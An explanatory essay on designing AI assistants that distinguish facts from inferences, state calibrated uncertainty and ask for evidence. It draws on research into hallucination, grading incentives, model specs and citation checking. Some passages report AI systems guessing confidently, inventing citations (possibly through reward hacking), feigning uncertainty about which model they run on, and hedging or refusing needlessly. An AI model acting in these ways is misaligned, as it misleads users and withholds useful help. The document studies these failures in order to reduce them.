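# Designing AI assistants to separate fact from inference, state uncertainty and ask for evidence

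## What the three behaviours are and why assistants guess by default

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in conversation. Most run on a large language model, a statistical model of text that builds its reply one word or word fragment at a time. An assistant can copy a date from a document or make one up, and the two sentences will look equally fluent. Researchers call confident, plausible falsehoods hallucinations. To limit the harm, an assistant can separate what it has evidence for from what it has inferred, state how sure it is, and ask for missing evidence before it answers. These three behaviours make replies longer, and the user sometimes has to find the missing evidence.

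### The crashing application

A user writes that an application has crashed at every launch since yesterday's update, and asks why. A poor assistant answers: "The update corrupted your settings file. Delete the settings folder and reinstall." This may be right, but the user never mentioned a settings file. If the fault is in, say, a graphics driver, following this advice will delete the user's settings without fixing the crash.

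A better reply would be: "You've told me the app crashes at launch and that this began after yesterday's update. The update probably caused it, given the timing, but I haven't seen anything that confirms this. My best guess, at about 40%, is that the new version can't read a settings file. I'm assuming you're on a desktop computer. Could you paste the last twenty lines of the error log? They should show which component failed."

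The opening sentence of that reply consists of supported claims, which are statements backed by identifiable evidence such as a document, a tool result or, here, something the user reported. A fact in this sense can still be false, since the user may misremember when the crashes began. The claim that the update caused the crash is an inference, because the assistant derives it from evidence that does not state it. The desktop computer is an assumption, something the assistant takes as given without evidence so that it can proceed. "Probably" is a hedge, wording that lowers the stated certainty of a claim.

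The 40% is the assistant's stated confidence in its diagnosis. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the statements prove right, so it can only be judged over many cases. If the assistant is well calibrated, about 40% of the diagnoses to which it gives 40% should turn out correct. If the assistant had declined to name any cause, because it did not or could not know, that would have been abstention. The request for the log is an evidence request, which asks the user to supply material that the answer depends on. A clarifying question asks what the user means or wants, such as whether "crashes" means that the window closes or that it freezes. The user can answer that question from memory, whereas the log takes some work to find.

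### Why pretraining produces errors

Developers build a model in stages, as described in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by the OpenAI researcher Adam Kalai. In pretraining, the developer trains the model on a huge body of text until it predicts the next word well. The result, a base model, continues whatever text it receives. In post-training, the developer turns the base model into an assistant. People rate or compare its replies, and training shifts the model towards the ones they prefer. The developer also sets tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, and rewards correct answers. The ratings have a side effect, a tendency to agree with users, which *A practical risk framework for large language model use* treats as most dangerous when people want criticism of their own interpretation. A user who already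 blames the update is in much that position.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Their explanation of such errors has two parts, and the first concerns only pretraining.

Suppose someone uses the base model as a judge of statements. It accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold and rejects it otherwise, and the test is an even mix of true statements and random false ones. Kalai and colleagues proved that

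error rate of the model's own text ≥ 2 × (misjudgement rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

where V is the set of valid statements, E the set of plausible but false ones, and δ measures miscalibration at the threshold. The judge can fail in two ways. It may accept a falsehood, which means that the model gives that falsehood a high probability and will tend to produce it. Or it may reject a truth, which means that the model has put too little probability there, and a calibrated model must then have put the remainder somewhere else, mostly on falsehoods. The 2 appears because truths and falsehoods each make up only half of the judge's test. For birthdays the two subtracted terms are small: there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, and ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero.

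A model can learn to judge spelling, and rarely gets it wrong, because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, a base model's error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. This estimate comes from an old statistical method that uses the number of things seen once to estimate how many remain unseen. It assumes the training text has no errors. Real text has many, which should raise the error rate further.

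Whether the errors are therefore inevitable depends on whether abstaining counts as an error. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program never hallucinates if it answers from a fixed list of questions, does sums on a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know". Such a program would be too limited to be a useful assistant, but it shows that models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining. This raises the question of why post-training does not teach them to abstain more often.

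### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess

The second part of the explanation is how tests are scored. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, a guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, while "I don't know", a hedge or a request for clarification scores zero. Guessing therefore has the higher average score whenever p is above zero, even at 1 in 365 for a birthday. If two models are identical except that one expresses uncertainty and the other always guesses, the one that guesses will rank higher. On such a test, the careful reply about the crashing application would score zero, and the one about the settings file would score a point whenever it happened to be right.

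Kalai and colleagues examined how common this grading is in ten benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, from four prominent leaderboards as of June 2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". These included GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, and SWE-bench, which uses pass-or-fail tests to grade a model's repairs to real software. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a fair reply with issues such as factual errors or hallucinations scores 5 or 6, while a reply that does not help the user solve the problem scores 3 or 4, so an honest "I don't know" may well score lower than a partly invented answer.

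Ten tests are a small but influential sample. One of the four leaderboards comes from a larger collection that includes questions whose correct answer is "I don't know". Practice has also changed a little since then. Horokh and Rizzo report that in 2026 Anthropic used a score that deducts a point for each wrong answer, so a guess lowers the expected score if it is less than 50% likely to be right.

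Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) revised the argument for the journal *Nature* in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They gave two OpenAI models the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark, once without comment and once with a note that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should make its best guess.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
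|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question alone | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question alone | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini ranks higher by accuracy even though it gives more than three times as many wrong answers. A developer who looks only at accuracy would also reject some changes that reduce errors. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Errors fell for all four, but so did accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and from 37% to 34% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

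### How far incentives explain the guessing

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the original paper, acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Evaluations influence models through developers, who use the scores to choose data, methods and finished models. Human ratings may be a second influence. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes models that learn to sound confident and fluent because this correlates with reward. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) is less pessimistic about comparison by human judges. In its theoretical model, an evaluator with partial knowledge tries to pick out the better-informed of competing systems. The system that has the relevant source can still do best by reporting truthfully, though it has some incentive to tell evaluators what they already believe.

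There is little direct experimental evidence. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions about court cases, scientific papers and medical studies to twelve openly available versions of models, some base and some post-trained. Post-training raised the rate of invented citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations raised the rate in the post-trained versions but not in the base ones, and the two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. This fits the idea that training rewards answers that look supported. But Naboulsi had predicted, before collecting data, that the rise would concentrate where invention is most tempting, and it did not. A model that supplies citations simply because the user asked for them could produce the same figures. Naboulsi concludes that the reward is a possible but unproven cause, and that settling the question would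 take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), a published rebuttal of the OpenAI paper, argues that a language model does not choose between answering and holding back. On this view, the model cannot detect that it lacks grounds for an answer because it has no access to the world, and incentives can change only the surface of its behaviour.

The figures for GPT-5-mini count against the strong form of this claim. Without an instruction to guess, the model answered about 37% of the questions and got 43% of those right. When told to guess, it answered nearly all of them, but accuracy rose by only 5.8 percentage points, so only about one in ten of the extra answers was right. The model had therefore mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. At least on short factual questions, something in the model tracks when it lacks grounds for an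 answer, and a one-sentence instruction was enough to remove the resulting caution.

### Three failures that need different remedies

Behind the same confident wrong answer there may be any of three failures, and the cure for one can be useless against another.

The assistant may lack the information. In the crash case, the cause is in a log that the assistant has not seen, so further reasoning cannot supply it. The assistant should get the evidence by searching, running a tool or asking the user, and abstain if none is available. Search alone does not remove the incentive to guess, because right-or-wrong grading still favours a guess when the search finds nothing.

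In other cases, the model may have a signal of doubt that does not appear in its reply. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays in three attempts. The variation was a sign that it did not know, but each reply on its own looked certain. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models for a confidence figure along with each answer to 99 trivia questions. A randomly chosen right answer had a higher figure than a randomly chosen wrong one about 94% to 96% of the time. So models can often express their doubt when asked, and the remedy is a prompt or a training method that gets them to do so.

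A model's wrong answers do not always change when it is asked again. When Meyer and colleagues had two models answer the same questions three more times, four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight were the same in every sample. These numbers are small, but an assistant that asks for evidence only when its answers vary would have missed those errors. Outside evidence is the safer check for mistakes of this kind.

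OpenAI also lists limited ability among the reasons why a model cannot answer. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The word was in the question, so the user had nothing to add. A related model counts correctly by spelling the word out letter by letter, so a better method or a stronger model helps here. Without either, the assistant could have expressed uncertainty here too, since its answers varied between 2 and 3.

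The remaining failure arises when the question is underspecified. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. They exclude such cases from their theory because the prompt and reply alone do not reveal the error. In practice the failures often overlap. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, the chatbots gave a statistical term, an investment fund and a "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and a sensible person would have asked where the user had seen the term. The remedy is a clarifying question, which better calibration cannot replace. If the user with the crashing application means that it freezes, an assistant can be justifiably 95% sure why such applications close at launch and still not address the user's problem.

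## Writing down how the assistant should behave

A developer who wants replies like the careful one about the crashing application has to describe them clearly enough for the engineers who train the model, the people who rate its replies and the testers to recognise them. "Be honest about uncertainty" is too vague, because one rater could accept "the update probably caused it" while another expects a paragraph of caveats. Several large developers now publish long descriptions of how their models should behave, known as model specs. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) points out that little independent guidance exists for writing them, so the developers' own texts are the natural place to start.

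OpenAI calls its text the Model Spec and has revised it several times since 2024. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the text is so detailed. An explicit text lets outsiders tell whether a behaviour is a fault or intended, and gives testers a list of what to measure. It also makes behaviour more predictable where the model cannot see the user's whole situation. OpenAI expects more intelligent models to need such a text too, because intelligence alone does not determine how to trade one value against another. Stating uncertainty involves such a trade, between the user's time and the risk of misleading them.

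### When uncertainty is worth stating

The Model Spec of 27 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) gives the rule of thumb that the assistant should communicate uncertainty whenever doing so "would (or should) influence the user's behavior". The user with the crashing application would probably wait before deleting the settings folder if they knew the diagnosis was a guess, so the assistant should tell them. The words "or should" extend the rule to a hasty user who would delete the folder anyway, so the assistant should not stop warning people because they tend to ignore warnings. Doubt about whether the update came out on a Tuesday or a Wednesday would not change what the user does, and OpenAI advises omitting such inessential details.

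The need for a warning grows with the assistant's uncertainty and with the harm a wrong answer could do, from mild embarrassment to physical injury. A grader can judge whether a warning is needed by asking what the user would do differently if warned. Graders will still disagree about some users, but over consequences rather than what honesty means.

OpenAI lists five sources of uncertainty. The examples in this table come from elsewhere in the Spec.

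| Source of uncertainty | Example | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of the model's knowledge or reasoning | A hard mathematics problem | A tool or another method |
| Outdated information | The population of Paraguay | A web search |
| Unclear intent or instructions | Colleges in "Rochester", a name that several cities share | Context or a question |
| Limits of what the world reveals | A company's private reasons for a takeover | Reporting what is public |
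| Future events | Whether a girlfriend will forgive the user for cheating | Admitting that the assistant cannot predict it |

OpenAI rejects a reply that gives Paraguay's 2022 census figure as the current population, even though the reply names its source. The assistant should have searched for a newer estimate. Search cannot help when a user asks whether their girlfriend will forgive them. The failing reply in that example is "I'm sure she'll forgive you", a confident forecast meant to comfort. Asking the user for evidence is pointless in cases like this, since the user doesn't have the missing information either.

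OpenAI also gives each part of the Spec a level of authority. The guidance on uncertainty is a "guideline", the weakest level, which context alone can override. A user who clearly wants short answers may therefore get fewer hedges. The rule against lying is one level higher, and only an explicit instruction can override it. It forbids the assistant from deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding, so a preference for short answers does not justify hiding a serious doubt.

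An explicit instruction can, however, produce false uncertainty. In one example, a company tells its bot not to reveal which model it runs on. When a user asks directly, the bot replies that it isn't sure, and OpenAI marks the reply as compliant. The user cannot tell whether the bot is really unsure.

### The ranking and its worked examples

OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Unlike right-or-wrong grading, this ranking places declining to answer above any wrong answer. It also places a hedged right answer below a confident one, which discourages over-hedging, or expressing doubt where the assistant is reliable. OpenAI adds that the assistant should respond to the ranking by trying to reduce its uncertainty, through reasoning or tools, and not by concealing it.

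In two of the examples, a user asks for the MD5 hash of a word. MD5 turns any text into a 32-character string that nobody can guess by looking at the text. The string for "hello" appears in many online programming tutorials, so the model has memorised it. OpenAI accepts a reply that gives only the string. It also accepts a longer reply in which the assistant recommends a dedicated tool and explains why it can still recall this hash. It rates a reply that says "If I remember correctly" before the right string as having "minor issues".

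For "gremlin", which the model has not memorised, the assistant should say that it isn't sure and recommend a tool. Inventing a string is a violation even if the assistant adds "I believe", though it is worse without those words. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible strings, so an invented one has practically no chance of being right, and "I believe" wrongly suggests that it has a real chance.

These two examples are easy to grade, because anyone can compute both hashes. But the right behaviour depends on the assistant. A model that has memorised the hash of "gremlin" should give it, and an assistant that can run code should compute it. A team that copies the examples has to check them against its own system.

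Another user asks how many species of megafauna, or large animals, went extinct in the last ice age. OpenAI accepts "over 100" and "100-150" but rejects 127, even though it falls within that range, because an exact number implies that somebody has made an exact count. For uncertain quantities, OpenAI wants round numbers, ranges or words such as "about".

When a user asks why Acme Company wants to acquire XYZ Corporation, OpenAI accepts a reply that attributes one reason to published reports, offers another that might apply, and adds that neither company has officially confirmed anything. This wording lets the user see that the existence of the reports is a supported claim and the additional reason is an inference. A reply that begins "Acme wants to acquire XYZ because..." fails because the assistant cannot verify the motive. Replying that it is hard to say and all just speculation also fails,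 since the user learns nothing.

OpenAI's grades for a hard mathematics problem do not quite fit the ranking, which puts "no answer" above a hedged wrong answer. OpenAI finds minor issues if the assistant tries two approaches and then admits that it could not solve the problem, or if it gives a flawed solution but says which assumption it is unsure of. Immediately refusing with "This question is too hard for me" gets the worse grade of violation, as does a confident wrong solution. The hedge also earns more credit here than it did for "gremlin". Naming the assumption shows the user where the solution may fail, whereas "I believe" gave them nothing to check.

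### Why the ranking does not settle when to decline

An assistant must choose what to do before it knows whether its answer is right. That choice depends on how much worse one outcome is than another, as well as on their order. The values below are illustrative. Both columns follow OpenAI's order, and giving no answer scores zero.

| Outcome | Trivia question | Drug dose |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 10 | 10 |
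| Hedged and right | 8 | 8 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged and wrong | −2 | −300 |
| Confident and wrong | −5 | −1,000 |

Let p be the probability that the assistant's answer is right. For the trivia question, a hedged answer has an average value of 8p − 2(1 − p), which is above zero when p exceeds 20%. A confident answer has an average value of 10p − 5(1 − p), which is higher than the hedged answer's when p exceeds 60%. For the drug dose, the two thresholds are about 97.4% and 99.7% by the same calculation.

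An assistant that is 90% likely to be right should therefore answer the trivia question confidently, for an average of 8.5. It should decline to give the dose at 90% and, if it can, look it up, because giving the dose averages −22.8 with a hedge and −91 without one.

Declining can also do harm. If the user will otherwise guess the dose, giving no answer might be worth −50, which still fits OpenAI's order. The threshold for a hedged answer then falls to about 81%, and an assistant at 90% should give the dose with a warning. If users ignore the hedge, a hedged wrong dose does as much harm as a confident one, and with declining again worth zero, the threshold rises to about 99.2%.

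OpenAI asks for more caution when the stakes are high, and mentions wrong medication doses among the errors it wants to prevent. But it sets no values for the gaps, and could hardly do so for every product that other companies build on its models, so a team building a pharmacy assistant has to set them itself.

### What OpenAI changed in 2026

OpenAI has since revised the Spec. In August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits". A larger revision followed on 29 October. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the guidance now follows five underlying values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as being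 truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that OpenAI also dropped most of its style rules.

KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes a new section on context in OpenAI's Model Spec. Under this section, the model should distinguish what the user has said from what it has concluded itself. It should not claim to have saved, deleted or forgotten something unless it knows it has. When a matter is unclear or sensitive, or an action is expensive, the model should state its assumption or ask. In one example, an agent that automatically pays bills asks the user before paying if the bank details have changed.

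The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. For instance, guidelines are still weak defaults that context can override. The test for stating uncertainty, the ranking and the hash examples concern substance more than style, which is some reason to expect them to survive a cut in style rules. Their wording may still have changed, so a team that borrows from the 2025 text should cite it by date and compare it with the current one.

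Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers". Several considerations already support the same answer, so neither the model nor a reader learns what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. The example of the changed bank details seems open to this objection. Fraud is a real possibility, the payment may be hard to reverse and answering the question takes the user a few seconds, so almost any sensible rule would lead to the same behaviour.

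OpenAI says it chooses hard prompts near a decision boundary. The hash examples from 2025 do this well, since the two questions differ only in a word, and the right reply changes because the model has the answer to only one of them. A team can write similar pairs of examples, varying the stakes while keeping the assistant's confidence the same, or varying the evidence while keeping the stakes the same.

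### Anthropic's preference for judgement

Anthropic relies less on rules. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for its model Claude. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) presents the document as a detailed description of the values and behaviour the company wants from the model. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith set out the case for and against rules. Clear rules are predictable, and they make violations easier to identify and the model harder to manipulate, but they often fail in unforeseen situations. Good judgement can adapt to such situations but is less predictable. Anthropic generally prefers judgement, and sees the strongest case for rules where errors would be so severe that predictability becomes critical.

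Askell and Carlsmith also worry about what a model learns from a narrow rule. If a developer trains it always to recommend professional help on emotional topics, even when this does not serve the person, the model may generalise and come to care more about covering itself than about the person's needs. This is their present understanding of how training works. If they are right, a rule that every answer must carry a caveat could have a similar effect.

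The constitution's guidance on honesty covers calibration, forthrightness (volunteering what the user would want to know) and avoiding evasive vagueness. OpenAI's position is similar. It also wants the assistant to be forthright about its knowledge and confidence, and it opposes vagueness in rejecting the empty reply about Acme. Both companies see drawbacks to excessive caution. Askell and Carlsmith reject "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" help, and OpenAI announced in March 2026 that an update to one of its models would reduce unnecessary caveats, in response to user feedback.

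The documents differ more in how a grader can use them. OpenAI supplies graded sample replies, whereas Anthropic mostly explains its reasons and leaves the model to apply them. A small team that builds on someone else's model usually cannot train the model's character and works mainly through system prompts and test cases. Such a team needs rules that graders can apply, though it can still explain the purpose of each.

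Neither document guarantees the behaviour it describes. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and Anthropic makes a similar concession about Claude. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the Spec.

### A model rule

The rule below opens with a purpose, as Anthropic's approach suggests, and uses OpenAI's test for when to state uncertainty. When the stakes are high, it requires the assistant to name its evidence rather than meet a confidence threshold, because a grader can check for named evidence in a single reply. A team would need many graded answers to show that its assistant is right 97% of the time rather than 90%.

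The assistant should show users what they can rely on and what they should check. Before answering, it should settle what it can from the conversation, the documents and its tools. It should state a claim as fact only if it can point to evidence for it, including what the user has said, or if the claim is well-established general knowledge. It should mark what it has inferred or assumed. If a doubt would or should change what the user does, the assistant should say what is doubtful, why, and what would resolve it. It should leave out doubtful details that the user doesn't need. If an error would do the user little harm, it should give its best guess and call it a guess, or say that it doesn't know if it has no grounds for one. If an error could harm someone's health, money, data or legal rights, it should answer only from evidence it can name, and otherwise say what is missing and how to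 get it. It should give numbers no more precisely than the evidence allows. It should not hedge what it reliably knows, and if it may not reveal something, it should decline openly rather than claim ignorance.

To grade a reply, a tester needs to know the right answer, the evidence the assistant could have obtained and how serious an error would be. The team should write these down for each test question before it sees any replies. It should also add pairs of examples near the boundary.

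One such pair can involve the crashing application. Suppose the assistant is 40% sure that a damaged file is causing the crashes. If the remedy is to clear a cache (temporary files that the application rebuilds by itself), the assistant should suggest this as a guess, because a failed attempt takes the user a minute. If the remedy is to delete the settings folder, the assistant should ask for the error log first. A reply that recommends deleting the folder straight away breaks the rule even if the deletion fixes the crash.

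## Marking which statements are facts, inferences and assumptions

To follow the model rule, the assistant has to mark each claim separately, because one sentence can mix fact, inference and assumption. In "The update corrupted your settings file", for example, the user reported the update, but the assistant assumed that a settings file exists and inferred that the update corrupted it.

### The rule that US intelligence analysts follow

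US intelligence analysts have worked under a similar rule since 2007. NIU, the US intelligence agencies' university, traces the rule partly to a flawed October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which used terms of confidence without explaining them. In 2004 Congress ordered reviews of whether intelligence reports properly express their uncertainty. Intelligence Community Directive 203 then set standards for analysts based on this demand.

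*Analytic Standards* (2015), the current text from ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, says analysts must distinguish the underlying information from their assumptions ("suppositions used to frame or support an argument") and from their judgments (conclusions drawn from information, analysis and assumptions). They should state an assumption when it is the "linchpin" of an argument or bridges a key gap in the information, and explain what follows if it is wrong. Where appropriate, they should also name signs that would change the judgment. Underlying information can be false, so analysts describe what affects its quality, such as its age or the chance of deception. They may not avoid difficult judgments merely to reduce the risk of being wrong.

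Most of this suits an assistant. The linchpin test limits how many assumptions it has to state. For example, "I'm assuming you're on a desktop computer" is worth saying only if the advice would differ on a phone. When an assistant names what would change its judgment, it can then ask the user for that evidence. The duty to make difficult judgments stops it from listing facts and leaving the diagnosis to the user.

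An analyst can reopen the report that a statement came from, but a language model keeps no record of which training text a statement came from, and its account of what it relied on may be false. Analysts also receive annual training, and their agencies regularly review finished work, whereas an assistant replies in seconds with nobody checking. The assistant's labels therefore need checks that the directive leaves to people.

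### From a draft to a marked reply

Suppose the user with the crashing application has pasted the error log, and the assistant has found the release notes by web search. It drafts this reply:

"Your app has crashed at every launch since yesterday's update because version 4.2 can't read old settings files. The error log shows that the app failed on settings.json. If you delete that file, the app will create a new one."

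The assistant first splits the draft into claims that can each be true or false on their own. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026) had a model do this to hospital summaries and told it to preserve negations, uncertainty, values and dates. A careless split can turn "probably not an infection" into "an infection". The assistant should also look for unstated claims that the draft depends on, such as that yesterday's update installed version 4.2.

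Next, it ties each claim to a source: the user, a document, a tool result, the model's training, or reasoning from these. Then it checks whether the source supports the claim. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written research reports, includes useful rules for this check. A source that supports only one component of a claim gives partial support. Several sources can support a claim jointly, but the checker may not add a premise the sources lack. A page that fails to load does not count as a contradiction.

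Finally, the assistant words each claim to match the result.

| Claim | Source | Result of the check | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The app has crashed at every launch since the update | The user | Supported | Omits it, since the user knows |
| It failed on settings.json | The error log | Supported | Names the log |
| Version 4.2 can't read old settings files | Release notes | Contradicted: version 4.2 converts them at first launch | Corrects it and names the notes |
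| Yesterday's update installed version 4.2 | None | An assumption that the diagnosis depends on | Adds "if" |
| The settings file is causing the crashes | Reasoning from the log, the notes and the timing | Plausible, but no source states it | Adds "probably" |
| The app will create a new settings file | The model's training | Usual for such apps, unconfirmed for this one | Says so and changes the advice |

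The marked reply reads:

"The log you pasted shows an error while the app was reading settings.json. According to the release notes, version 4.2 converts old settings files to a new format at first launch. If yesterday's update was to 4.2, that conversion probably failed. Many apps replace a missing settings file, but I haven't confirmed that yours does, so renaming the file is safer than deleting it."

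The reply has grown from 38 words to 63, but it now contains a corrected diagnosis and a step the user can undo. Adding labels to the draft without checking it would have kept the advice to delete the file.

A claim that fails the check may still be true. Dua and colleagues compared doctors' discharge summaries for 200 hospital stays with the earlier notes from each stay. The notes supported only 18.8% of the facts in the doctors' summaries, compared with about 65% of those in summaries by two language models. The doctors may have been just as accurate, because they could also draw on conversations with patients and decisions made at discharge. An assistant should therefore label such a claim "I found no source for this", since calling it false would require separate evidence.

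### Four forms of marking

The marked reply names its sources in ordinary sentences. A developer can also choose citations, separate sections or data fields.

| Form | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution in the sentence | "The log you pasted shows..." | A few extra words for each claim |
| Inline citation | A link to the release notes after the sentence | The user must open the page and find the passage |
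| Separate parts | A list headed "Known", then one headed "Inferred" | Conclusions stand apart from their evidence, so the assistant often has to repeat it |
| Machine-readable fields | A record holding the claim, its source and the label "inference" | The model generates more text, and someone must build software to use it |

A citation takes the least space but may take the most effort to use. Rasheed and Banerjee (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that the main difficulty in checking an AI-written research report is tracing which passage supports which sentence. Software can do some of this tracing. *PaperTrail* (2026) presents an interface that breaks both the answer and the source papers into claims and evidence, then matches them.

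Machine-readable fields can be very detailed. In *GenProve*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to follow each sentence with the number of the document, the number of the supporting sentence and one of three labels. The label is "quotation" if the answer copies or closely paraphrases the source, "compression" if it summarises the source, and "inference" if it draws a conclusion from it. An answer in their data has about four of these tags, each with about two entries. The user doesn't need to see the tags, but generating them slows the reply a little.

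Marking every sentence makes the important marks harder to find. In the crash case, the user most needs to know that the diagnosis is a guess and that nobody has confirmed the app will replace the file, but labels on the other claims would look just as important. In most conversations, the assistant should therefore use attribution within the sentence, and only for claims that affect what the user does. It can keep the complete record in fields for software and testers. Separate sections for facts, inferences and assumptions suit longer documents in which many conclusions rest on the same evidence. Experiments with people are needed to find out how much users notice any of these marks.

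### Whether cited sources support the claims

A link can work and lead to a relevant page that does not support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested whether links worked, whether pages were on topic and whether they supported the claims in research reports that 14 models wrote with web search. For the eleven commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims attached to them. A user who clicks a link and sees a relevant page has therefore learned little about whether the claim is right.

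When Onweller and colleagues let models search more, by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures may somewhat understate support, because the software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, and the model that graded the claims had to count uncertain cases as failures.

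Citations often support only part of a claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations of real papers by three models answering biomedical research questions. About 37% of the citations fully supported the claim, 47% supported part of it and 16% did not support it. When support is partial, the assistant can often keep the citation and narrow the claim.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) looked for where errors enter the reports of three open research systems. In these systems, some components summarise web pages, others combine the summaries into notes, and a main component assembles the report. The shares of sentences needing a citation that had a supporting one were 59%, 29% and 7% in the three systems' final reports. Components that summarised one page at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of sentences. In the best of the three systems, mistakes appeared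 in 62% of sentences in summaries of several pages at once and 71% of sentences in the notes. So an assistant combining sources should work from extracts of the originals where it can.

Hirsch and colleagues also told the main component of that system not to use information that lacked citations. On a larger set of questions, the share of supported sentences rose from 64.5% to 69.6%. The standard errors were three to four points, so some of that gain may be due to chance.

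#### Accurate quotations that prove nothing

Software can confirm that quoted words appear in a source, which makes a quotation seem safer than a link. But *Reading Is Not Leaking* (Al Ameen, 2026) shows that this check may establish little. Al Ameen gave four models the public records of sixteen invented companies, asked up to 128 questions about each company, and told the models to answer only from the records and quote them exactly. Depending on the model, 70% to 99% of the answers with citations contained only word-for-word quotations.

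Al Ameen then blindly audited the correct answers whose quotations were all accurate, checking whether the cited text established the answer. He repeated the experiment after adding articles that stated many of the facts plainly.

| Model | Citation established the answer: original records | With the added articles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 65% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 | 30% | 74% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 27% | 74% |
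| Llama 3.1 8B | 3% | 48% |

Every answer in the table was correct, so a test of accuracy would have missed the problem. A test for invented quotations would have missed it too. In one case, a model said that a company was not preparing to raise money and supported this with a sentence about the previous year's accounts. Most of the companies were not raising money, so "no" was a good guess, but the quotation made it look like a finding. The companies were invented and only one researcher did the audit, although a second judge agreed on 109 of 120 cases. The improvement with plainer records suggests that quotations are least reliable when the evidence is weak, which is when users most need them.

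Al Ameen attributes this to the model producing the answer and the quotation together, with nothing to make the answer follow from the quotation. He proposes asking the question again with only the quoted text supplied, to see whether the answer still follows. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) applies the same idea to passages retrieved from a longer text. It also reports that when a model listed line numbers as evidence for its answers, roughly half of that evidence was not verifiable.

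A separate checking step can catch some of these errors. *ScientistCrew* (2026) describes a paper-writing system with a component that only audits citations. The researchers changed some citations to point to the wrong paper, and this component found all of them in three repetitions without flagging any unchanged citations. Errors that a model makes on its own may be harder to spot than planted ones, so a developer should also test the checker on real replies.

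### Filtering claims with a statistical guarantee

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes conformal factuality, a method for controlling how often a whole reply is free of errors, which developers cannot learn from checking claims one at a time. The system splits a reply into claims and scores each for how likely it is to be true, for example by generating five more replies and counting how many contain the claim. It then removes every claim that scores below a threshold and joins the rest.

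The threshold comes from a calibration set, a sample of questions for which people have checked each claim in the model's replies. For each question, the developer finds the lowest threshold that would have removed all the false claims. With n questions and an acceptable error rate α, the developer sorts these thresholds from low to high and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For a new question,

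P(every remaining claim is true) ≥ 1 − α

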